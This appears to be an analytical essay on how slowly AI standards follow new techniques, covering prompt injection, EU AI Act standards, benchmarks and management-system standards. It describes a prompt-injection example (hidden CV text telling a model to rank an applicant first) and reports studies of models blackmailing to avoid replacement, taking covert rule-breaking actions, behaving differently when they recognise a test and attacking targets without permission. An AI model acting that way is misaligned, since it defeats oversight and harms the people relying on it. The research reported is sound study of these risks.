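In December 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image. Such altered images are called adversarial examples. In 2017, other researchers got a network to misread a stop sign by putting stickers on it.

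The first guidance from ISO and IEC was a Technical Report published in March 2021, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which surveyed ways to measure a network's robustness. A full standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, followed in August 2023, nine years and eight months after the demonstration. It explains how to use mathematical proof to find how far an input can change before the network's answer might change. This is useful for checking robustness to small changes in pixels but less useful for stickers, and the proofs become very hard to compute for large networks. According to ETUC, a third part, on statistical methods, was about to go to a vote in November 2025.

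NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine learning in October 2019 but didn't publish the final version, NIST AI 100-2, until January 2024. By then it had to add attacks on language models. NIST published a new edition only fourteen months later, in March 2025. A catalogue is easier to revise than a set of requirements because nobody has to redesign a product when NIST adds an entry.

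Prompt injection became public in September 2022, when the engineer Riley Goodside demonstrated it and the programmer Simon Willison named it. In a prompt injection, a job applicant might hide white text in a CV that instructs an AI model to rank them first. The model can't reliably distinguish the employer's instructions from the applicant's because it receives both as text.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for programmers, put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications in August 2023, eleven months after the attack was demonstrated. ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI as a Technical Specification in April 2025. It announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026, three years and four months after the demonstration.

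ETSI was quick partly because it could build on an existing British government code of practice, and partly because it didn't try to specify a fix. Developers have to consider attacks such as prompt injection, test for them and limit what the system can do if one succeeds. These are sensible measures, but a company can take all of them and still have a model that follows instructions hidden in the text it reads. The short lag therefore reflects how quickly ETSI could describe the problem, while the time without an effective defence is still growing.

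### Language models

A large language model is trained on an enormous amount of text to predict text, and the same model can translate, write code or answer medical questions. These models reached a mass audience when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The timing was a coincidence, since Congress had ordered the framework two years earlier and NIST had already circulated two drafts. The framework has no section on language models, but a company with a chatbot could immediately use its four functions for managing AI risk: setting responsibilities ("govern"), working out the context and possible harms ("map"), testing ("measure") and acting on the results ("manage").

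Neutral wording left the same gap as it had for agile development in medical devices. Nothing in the framework conflicted with the new technique, but companies still had to work out for themselves which harms to look for. In July 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. The profile lists twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods and help with making weapons, and suggests around 200 actions, each under one of the framework's four functions. NIST was able to add the profile without changing the framework, much as the aviation committee added supplements to DO-178C.

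The profile took 20 months, and it is voluntary. China went further with a national standard, GB/T 45654, which took effect in November 2025. It requires providers of generative AI services to screen their training data and test their models with questions the models should refuse, many of them political. ISO and IEC were slower. In the same month, ETUC listed three of their documents as still under development: guidance on generative AI risks, a specification for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and a method for assessing text-generating systems.

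Deciding how to test a general-purpose model may be harder than agreeing on what it should do. Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, told a 2026 conference that standards describe what good looks like, "But they don't tell you how to measure good" (White, 2026, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*).

### Agents

AI agents, which can run commands, send messages or buy things, came into wide use in 2025, mostly for programming. An agent that misunderstands a request may delete a folder, whereas a chatbot would give a bad answer. Agents also make prompt injection more harmful, because an attacker who misleads an agent can use all of its permissions.

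Guidance arrived almost immediately, from four directions:

| Body | Document or project | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP | Guide to threats and defences, February 2025 | Published advice |
| OWASP | Top ten risks for agentic applications, December 2025 | Published advice |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Model governance framework for agents, January 2026 | Published, voluntary |
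| NIST | AI Agent Standards Initiative, February 2026 | Programme to develop standards |
| ISO and IEC | Amendments on agents to two general AI standards from 2022 | Planned in November 2025 |

OWASP published its first guide before most companies had agents. Singapore's framework is the closest of the published documents to a standard. It advises companies to limit an agent's access before deploying it, name the people responsible for it and decide which actions need a person's approval. This advice doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, so it may stay useful longer than a list of current attacks.

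In January 2026 NIST asked the public how to secure agents, and it launched its initiative a month later. White counts the initiative among the NIST resources that American organisations rely on, but at launch it was a plan for future work, with nothing yet for a company to comply with. The planned ISO and IEC amendments concern concepts and terminology, so they won't set out what developers should do either.

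Older standards partly cover agents. ETSI's security requirements apply to them, and a company can also apply the four functions of NIST's framework to them. Neither specifies, for example, how long an agent may work without supervision.

### The EU's high-risk standards

So far, missing standards have mostly meant a lack of advice, but the EU's AI Act also depended on standards that were not yet available. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, or has a listed sensitive use, such as sorting job applications. Developers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and legislators expected harmonised standards to supply the detail.

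| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21 |
| May 2023 | The European Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| April 2025 | The first deadline passes |
| June 2025 | The Commission revises its request and sets a deadline of August 2025 |
| August 2025 | The second deadline passes |
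| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, EN 18286 |
| 27 July 2026 | A law postponing the high-risk duties enters into force |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the listed purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records both missed deadlines. The standards bodies had given some warning in April 2025, when *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported that they expected to finish in 2026.

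EN 18286 describes a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to keep its products within the rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The standard had no legal effect until the Official Journal cited it in October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). All the other standards were then still under development. The Commission hadn't requested standards for general-purpose models, and pointed their developers to a code of practice instead.

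The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for products. The amending law delayed these dates by 16 and 12 months respectively. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so companies could be certain of the delay only six days before the first duties would have begun.

In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators blamed the postponement not only on late standards but also on other late guidance and on member states that were slow to set up national authorities. Even if JTC 21 had met its deadline, some countries would have had nobody in place to enforce the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and thinks the postponement only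 gave Brussels more time.

The delay also affects how old the text will be when companies have to rely on it. The working group agreed on its draft of EN 18286 in October 2025, 26 months before the first duties begin. Any agent or model introduced in between will fall under a text that was largely settled before it existed. This is probably manageable for a quality management standard, but specific tests for accuracy or bias are more likely to become outdated.

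### Why the EU's standards were late

The simplest explanation is that the deadline was too short. The Commission allowed 23 months, but EN 18286 took about 38 months from request to adoption. That is a normal pace for a standards body, close to the 40 months that IETF documents took in Huitema's sample. EN 18286 was also the first standard in the set to be finished, so the average for the whole set will be longer.

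The committee also had to start before legislators had finished the Act, and drafters can't settle the details of a requirement while its wording may still change. The EU published the final text 14 months after the request, only nine months before the first deadline.

Disputes and consensus rules also slow the work. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote in 2024 that agreement on new projects and their scope had often been hard to reach. The committee's chair, Hallensleben (2025), counted about 200 experts working in it directly and over 1,000 more at national level, many of whom had never drafted a standard. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated arguments about working methods, participation and governance.

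In September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, which suggests that it thought workload was part of the problem. In October, it decided that drafts that passed their public vote could skip the final vote, and that small groups of active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. Bertuzzi (2025), in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, reported strong opposition from specialists, some of whom thought the decision broke the organisations' own rules. The law firm CMS (2025) reported that committee members also warned that the decision could undermine consensus.

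These measures offer a rough test of how much the procedure mattered. If formal votes and large meetings had been the main obstacle, several standards should have appeared within a year. By October 2026, only EN 18286 had gained legal effect. Its working group had reached unanimous agreement on 14 October 2025, the day the board's meeting began, so the small drafting groups can't have produced that agreement. Skipping a vote may have saved some weeks afterwards.

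Comparing the drafts suggests that the delays had a different cause, the lack of established practice in some areas. The drafts all went through the same committee under the same rules, but at very different speeds. In November 2025, when the quality management draft was already out for public comment, the groups responsible for dataset quality and bias didn't yet have a working draft, according to ETUC. Companies have run quality management systems for decades, but nobody had agreed on how to measure bias in a hiring tool or how much is too much. Smith makes the same point about the request as a whole, which asked for standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art".

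The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, which covers the security of connected products, provides some support. The European Commission requested standards for it in February 2025. The first came out in November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That took about 21 months, a little over half as long as EN 18286, in a field where engineers already had plenty of established practice to write down. This is only one comparison, and the two laws differ in other ways.

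The Commission's own demands probably added to the difficulty. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had reviewed every draft in February 2025 and found problems with their scope, structure and level of detail. It had also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for the quality management requirements because that standard rests on a different understanding of risk. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own quality management standard. The rejection may have been right, since a company gets a legal benefit from following a harmonised standard, but it removed the quickest option.

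Cutting consensus further would put the standards' legitimacy at risk. Hallensleben (2025) argues in *Generative AI and international standardization* that standards draw their legitimacy from including everyone with a stake in them, though he concedes that this has limits in practice. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI work. The Commission answered with a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Publishing drafts and listening to more people would make the standards fairer without speeding them up.

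New techniques play little part in any of these explanations. JTC 21 was late mainly because it had to settle questions nobody had settled before, with too little time and too many people. Slower AI development would have helped only a little.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

The table separates guidance from full standards, and counts Publicly Available Specifications and Technical Specifications as guidance even though they can contain requirements.

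| Technique or attack | Counted from | First interim guidance | First full standard in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks in cars | About 2015 | ISO/PAS 21448, January 2019: about 3½ years | UL 4600, April 2020, for self-driving vehicles: about 5 years. ISO 21448, June 2022: about 7 years |
| Neural networks in aircraft | About 2015 | EASA concept paper, December 2021: about 6½ years | Still a draft in late 2025: at least 10 years |
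| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, March 2021: 7 years 3 months | ISO/IEC 24029-2, August 2023: 9 years 8 months |
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | OWASP list, August 2023: 11 months | ETSI EN 304 223, January 2026: 3 years 4 months |
| Language models | November 2022 | OWASP list, August 2023, for security: 8 months. NIST profile, July 2024: 20 months | NIST framework, January 2023, in general terms: 2 months. GB/T 45654 in China, November 2025: almost 3 years |
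| Agents | About mid-2025 | OWASP guide, February 2025: before wide use | ISO and IEC still planning amendments in November 2025 |

Averaging the columns would favour the newer techniques, so comparing them all at the same age is fairer. Eighteen months after their starting dates, all three newer cases had some guidance and none of the three older ones did. After four years, none of the older cases had a full standard. Prompt injection and language models, the two newer cases that have reached that age, both had one that addressed them specifically.

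Guidance is clearly arriving sooner. Full standards seem to be too, but the evidence for that is much thinner. It comes from one European security standard, which covers only part of the problem, and one national standard that focuses heavily on political content. The widely applicable ISO and IEC documents on language models were still drafts after three years, and the EU's harmonised standards, which carry the most legal weight, have been the slowest of the recent group to appear.

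Some of the improvement can happen only once. ISO and IEC didn't set up their AI subcommittee until 2017, almost four years after the first adversarial examples, so nobody in either organisation was responsible for the subject when it came up. By the time prompt injection arrived, committees, mailing lists and a shared vocabulary already existed. Work on later techniques will benefit from these too, but having them won't shorten the delay any further.

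Developers have also sped up. In the three years between ChatGPT's release and the first standards written for language models, they went from building chatbots that answer questions to building agents that carry out work. A committee that spent seven years on a standard for neural networks in cars could still publish it before carmakers had moved on to another technique. The lag for language models was less than half as long, but by the end of it the most urgent questions were about agents.

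## Standards that specify outcomes

Standards can avoid naming techniques that become outdated by specifying only the result, as ISO and IEC recommend. In the United States, the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations all favoured such rules, which lawyers call performance standards, according to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015).

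The argument that outcome-based standards last longest has four premises:

1. The goal stays the same when techniques change.
2. Testers can measure whether a system achieves it.
3. The measurement stays valid when techniques change.
4. Developers aim at the goal, and not just at a good measurement.

All four hold for ISO and IEC's example, the strength of a table. People still want strong tables, the same load test works on oak and plastic, and a manufacturer can hardly build a table that is strong only in the laboratory.

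The Mercatus Center, an American research centre, argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules about design. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, the law professor Coglianese (2017) considers the case for them largely theoretical, because researchers have rarely studied how they work in practice. He warns that they can work badly where nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

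### Does the goal stay the same?

The premise that the goal will last is the safest of the four. Programmers have changed how they write aircraft software several times since 1982, but the goal of landing safely hasn't changed. A lasting goal can still be too narrow, though. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes how US regulators required child-resistant medicine containers. Many adults also struggled to open them, and some then left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a requirement that adults be able to open the containers.

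A standard that lists goals for general-purpose AI can be complete when it is published and become incomplete later, because people find new uses for the same model. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen. If the restaurant later lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could kill a customer, and testing how accurately the model takes orders would not protect against that.

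*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) concludes that uniform performance tests for AI as a whole are unrealistic, but makes an exception for narrow uses such as AI-assisted braking, which can be tested the same way as any other brakes. The exception can also apply to a general-purpose model built into a product with one job, such as checking legal citations. Outcome-based standards therefore suit finished products better than the models inside them.

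### Why testing can't show that failures are very rare

The failures that matter most in safety are often the rarest, which makes them the hardest to measure. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of *λ* failures an hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is exp(−*λn*). If testers see no failures in *n* hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made that result less than 5% likely. Setting exp(−*λn*) equal to 0.05 gives a rate of about 3/*n*. So after 3,000 hours without a failure, they can claim only that the system fails less than once in 1,000 hours on average.

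| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 12½ days |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The last row is the usual limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that even at this limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They also note that the limit excludes software faults. Aviation regulators set a number for the hardware and rely on DO-178 for the software.

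*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines several ways around the problem. One is to run many copies at once, but the flight systems it considers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. AI developers, by contrast, can run thousands of copies of a model.

Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Just finding the last fault that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The rarest faults are the slowest to appear, so testing brings diminishing returns. In one system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers can't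 simply count the failure-free hours from before the fix. AI developers face this problem whenever they retrain a model.

Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. An AI model used to check another may also fail on the same inputs as the model it checks, especially if the two have similar training data.

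Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing, unless testers have other reasons to trust it, such as its simple design. If a standard requires a very low failure rate, developers therefore have to rely largely on evidence other than the test to conclude that a system meets it.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that developers can usefully quantify software reliability in at least some cases, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard that doesn't call for it. He expects standards' explicit objectives to continue to omit such numbers, because quantification isn't practical for every system. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard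 IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

Testing works for less extreme targets. Suppose a standard requires an AI agent to complete 10,000 test runs without permanently losing any data. A clean result rules out a loss rate above 0.03%, but a company that gives its agent a million tasks a month could still have up to 300 losses a month. Three million clean runs would lower that limit to about one loss a month. Running that many tests would be expensive but possible. In either case, the test tasks have to resemble the real ones.

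### Tests that models outgrow

Even a good measurement can stop being useful when the technology improves. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. GPT-5 Pro later raised the record to 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6%, which left almost no room to measure further improvement.

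The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven. Epoch AI had already increased the amount of text models could work with on each problem tenfold in November 2025, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. But the faulty problems can't explain most of the rise, because giving the early models credit for all of them would have added at most 38 percentage points.

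The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the institute had hardened the network without deliberately planting a way in, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it.

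In both cases, the goal remained relevant after the test went stale. Governments still want to know whether a model can break into a company's network, and the institute has an answer for these two models. But it can't use the same network to find out which of them is more dangerous, or how they would do against a better defence.

How quickly a standard goes stale depends on which result it requires. If a model must be unable to break into a named network, a model that becomes capable of it fails, as it should. The greater risk is a safety test that every model passes. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would attack targets without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good news about Astra, but testers can't use the test to detect any further improvement, and they could miss a fault that its tasks don't trigger.

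Testers can often replace a test that models have outgrown. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models might have seen these flaws before, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. The scores fell to 39% and 5.5%, again showing a clear difference between the models.

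### Volkswagen and aiming at the measure

For nearly seven years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that met US limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times as much on the road. The cars' software apparently detected the laboratory equipment and changed how the engine ran. Regulators discovered this only after a small non-profit organisation paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

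Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* describes how manufacturers in the 1990s programmed truck engines to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads used in the official test. On the open road, the engines switched to a setting that saved fuel but released over a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides. The manufacturers denied installing illegal "defeat devices" and settled the case for $83 million.

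In both cases the limits on nitrogen oxides were still current, but a change of technique had undermined the test. An engine with purely mechanical controls runs much the same in a laboratory as on a road, but a computer-controlled engine can run differently. The drafters had anticipated this enough to ban defeat devices, but a ban doesn't help much if testers rarely check cars on the road.

Manufacturers can also fail people without cheating. Early US air bags met a standard that used crash-test dummies the size of an average man. The air bags protected many people but killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. An AI developer could make the same mistake by improving a model on the kinds of questions in a published test while neglecting the questions users ask.

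### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect one. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

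A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and there is evidence that it does. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models in a fictional company where they could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. In one version, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. This is only a correlation. A model that was already going to behave well might have been more inclined to call the situation a test.

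In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found causal evidence that awareness of being tested affects this behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when they made the models more aware and more common when they made them less aware. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

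The models in these studies are now old. Researchers could study recognition partly because the models wrote down their reasoning, which may become less useful as evidence. In tests that asked models to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

A model's ability to recognize tests also undermines statistical estimates of rare failures. Three million runs without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate in tests, but that bound applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there. Running the same test more times can't fix this. Monitoring models in real use would help, much as road tests helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating, but it finds some failures only after they have done harm.

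### Technology-neutral laws

A law that names no specific technology resembles an outcome-based standard, but it doesn't have to state a measurable result, because courts can decide what it means in each case. Dickinson relies on this when he argues for general law over rules made for AI: "Fraud is still fraud. Harm is still harm."

The US Copyright Act of 1976 is a hard case for his view because its drafters tried to allow for technologies they couldn't foresee. It protects works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed", and that wording has covered compact discs, web pages and phones.

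However, wording that still applies to a new technology can have a different effect. The Act gives copyright owners control over copying, and running a program copies it into the computer's memory. In 1993, in *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer*, a federal appeals court ruled that a repair company had infringed copyright by switching on its customers' computers, because this loaded software the company had no licence to use. Congress had to amend the law in 1998 to permit such repairs.

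The Act also uses neutral wording to cover transmissions to the public by "any device or process". A company called Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet, using a separate tiny antenna and a separate recording for each viewer, and argued that each transmission was therefore private. An appeals court sided with Aereo in 2013, but the Supreme Court ruled against it six to three in 2014, largely because the service resembled the cable television that Congress had meant to cover in 1976.

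Neutral wording kept the Act in use, but people still had to work out what the Act required, and an engineer can't wait for a court to do that.

### Fixing the goal and replacing the test

Defenders of outcome-based standards can accept most of these criticisms and reply that a standard should have layers. The top layer would state the goal, for example that an agent must not permanently destroy a customer's data. The next would set a limit, such as one loss in 100,000 tasks. The last would name the current test, which testers could replace without revising the other layers. NIST separates its requirements for cryptographic products from its list of approved algorithms for the same reason.

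Several of the failures described above support this reply. US regulators kept the goal of safer air bags but added dummies of different sizes, and they kept the goal of child-resistant containers but added a requirement about adults. *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, a summary by the compliance company Nimonik of research by Coglianese and Nash, reports that after the truck-engine case the US Environmental Protection Agency added limits that apply in ordinary driving and portable monitors for engines in use. In each case regulators kept the goal, but people were harmed before the test was changed. The emissions rules also became more complicated and prescriptive with each addition.

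A layered standard works only if someone can replace its test quickly enough. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted about 14 months from its launch until GPT-6 Astra's score, and its corrected version lasted about three months. At ISO and IEC, the votes and comment periods alone can take almost nine months. A committee could use its usual procedure for the goal, but it would need a faster one for the test.

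Whoever controls the test then has a great deal of power, because making the test harder effectively makes the standard stricter. Keeping test questions secret makes them harder for developers to train on, but also harder for outsiders to check for faults. FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, and developers had been quoting scores for over a year before Epoch AI found many errors in the benchmark. The Mercatus Center advises regulators to estimate the cost of measurement, plan how they will test compliance, and consider large penalties where cheating is likely or costly. This advice is sensible, and following it would take staff and money every year, not just when a committee writes the standard.

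Replacing the test doesn't help with failures too rare for any test to measure. A standard can still state the goal, but it must also require other evidence, such as a safety case or records of how the developer worked.

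## Standards that specify processes

A process-based standard can govern how a developer looks for failures even when they are too rare to test for. The best-known process-based standards are management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs a whole area of its work, such as quality (ISO 9001) or information security (ISO/IEC 27001).

### How a management system works

Suppose a company with 60 staff runs a booking website for dentists and wants an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. It has to go through five steps:

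1. **Scope.** The company decides which parts of the business to include. It chooses the website and the team that runs it, and leaves out the sales office.
2. **Risk assessment.** It works out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be, then compares the results with limits it has set for itself. One risk is that a former employee can still log in.
3. **Controls.** It chooses safeguards, such as closing accounts on the day somebody leaves. It checks its choices against Annex A, a list of possible controls at the back of the standard, and writes a "statement of applicability" that explains which of them it uses and why it omits the rest.
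4. **Audit.** Staff check whether people follow the procedures, and managers review the results. An outside auditor then does a similar check and issues a certificate, which lasts three years.
5. **Improvement.** When something goes wrong, the company finds the cause, fixes it and checks that the fix worked.

The company then repeats the cycle for as long as it wants to stay certified. Only Annex A mentions particular safeguards.

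### Three editions of ISO/IEC 27001

| | 2005 | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main clauses | Five | Seven, in an order shared with other ISO management standards | The same seven, with small additions |
| Risk assessment | Starts from assets, threats and weaknesses | The company chooses its own method | Same as 2013 |
| Annex A | 133 controls | 114 controls | 93 controls, 11 of them new |
| How companies use Annex A | Pick suitable controls from it and add others if necessary | Choose controls from any source, then compare them with it | Same as 2013 |

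The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 looked very different, but nearly all its duties carried over from the 2005 edition. It also changed how companies used Annex A, the standard's list of security controls. Companies now started from their own risks and used the list to check that they hadn't missed anything, which made the standard more durable.

ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* finds few new requirements in the main clauses of the 2022 edition, although it predicts that one about processes and their interactions will have a significant effect. The requirement to write a statement of applicability didn't change, according to the certification company DQS. The committee almost completely reorganised Annex A and shortened it, mostly by merging overlapping controls. The new controls cover subjects such as cloud security, secure coding and threat intelligence, according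 to Secure Controls Framework's *How does ISO 27001:2022 differ from ISO 27001:2013?*

The main duties therefore still applied after cloud hosting arrived. A certified company that moved its records to Amazon's servers in 2010 had to reassess its risks, even though Annex A had no control for cloud services.

Putting the controls in an annex did much less to keep the list of controls up to date, because Annex A is part of the standard and changing it takes the full ISO and IEC procedure. The list stayed almost the same for nine years, and companies then had three more years to switch to the new one. When the last 2013 certificates ended in October 2025, Amazon's cloud service was 19 years old. NIST can update its lists of approved algorithms more easily because they are separate documents, like the supplements to DO-178C.

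### When a regulator should require a process

Governments can also make this kind of planning compulsory, and *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when they should. A regulator can intervene when a company plans its work, carries it out or produces results. Rules that specify a technology are suitable if companies are alike and their technology is stable, and rules about results are suitable if the regulator can measure those results cheaply. If neither condition holds, regulating the planning may be the best option left.

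Food safety is one of the main examples. US meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect them, but the results can arrive after perishable meat has left the plant. Plants also vary too much for one set of equipment rules. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required each plant to identify the steps at which it could control contamination, set a limit for each step, monitor it and keep records. This system is called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP).

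Developers of advanced AI fit the same description, because they use different techniques that change quickly, and their worst possible failures are hard to measure in advance.

The conditions that make this approach attractive also make it hard to enforce. A regulator who doesn't understand a company's technology well enough to write rules for it may not be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer add that companies have little reason to write down a hazard inspectors would never find on their own, especially if it is expensive to fix. The FDA inspected fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line it picked wasn't running, so inspectors read only the paperwork.

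Regulators can also be slow to review companies' plans. Officials in the two largest meat inspection offices said they would need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Companies could change their plans without waiting for a committee, but years could pass before anyone competent checked the changes.

### Do these standards last because they demand little?

A sceptic could say that a duty to "assess risks" never goes out of date because it hardly requires anything. ISO/IEC 27001 is open to this criticism because each company sets its own scope and decides how much risk to accept. The booking company could decide to accept the risk of losing a day's appointments. An auditor would check that it followed its own method in deciding this and that a manager approved the decision. Another company with the same certificate might have far better security.

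Process standards do demand real work, however, and companies can struggle to meet them. When the Department of Agriculture examined 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant HACCP violations in 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis. These plants were less than 1% of the total and may not have been typical, but their failures show that thinking through what could go wrong is harder than it sounds.

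The duty also seems to have had some effect. Salmonella in meat fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product, after HACCP began, and illnesses from seven kinds of foodborne bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these are only before-and-after comparisons, so other changes could explain part of the improvement.

A process standard doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, as the sceptic says. But it did require real work from the food plants, and most of those examined hadn't finished it.

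### Does certification change results?

Well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification, so certified companies can do better even if it has no effect. Iñaki Heras and colleagues found this pattern in 2002, when they compared 400 Spanish companies certified to the ISO 9000 family of quality standards with 400 uncertified ones over several years. The certified companies performed better, but their performance did not improve after certification.

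David Levine and Michael Toffel reached a more favourable result in 2010. They studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that didn't. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales, employment and pay grew faster. The weakest benefit was in safety, where injury rates fell slightly but the total cost of injuries did not fall. Matching can't account for everything, since a company might seek a certificate because it already expects a large order.

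Capability maturity models grade software developers on their working practices, from level 1, where success depends on individual effort, to level 5, where the organisation measures its work and keeps improving it. In 2000, Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter studied 30 products from one large company and found that those developed with more mature processes were of higher quality. These processes took extra effort, but the time saved through better quality more than made up for it.

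In 2012, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter analysed 7,545 defects from one software company and found that severe defects were less likely where processes were more mature. The benefit was greater for large or complex systems, but smaller when requirements were unclear. Because the data came from a single company, differences between companies can't explain the result, but the company's staff and tools may have improved along with its processes. The finding about unclear requirements is discouraging for AI, because developers often can't specify exactly what a model should do.

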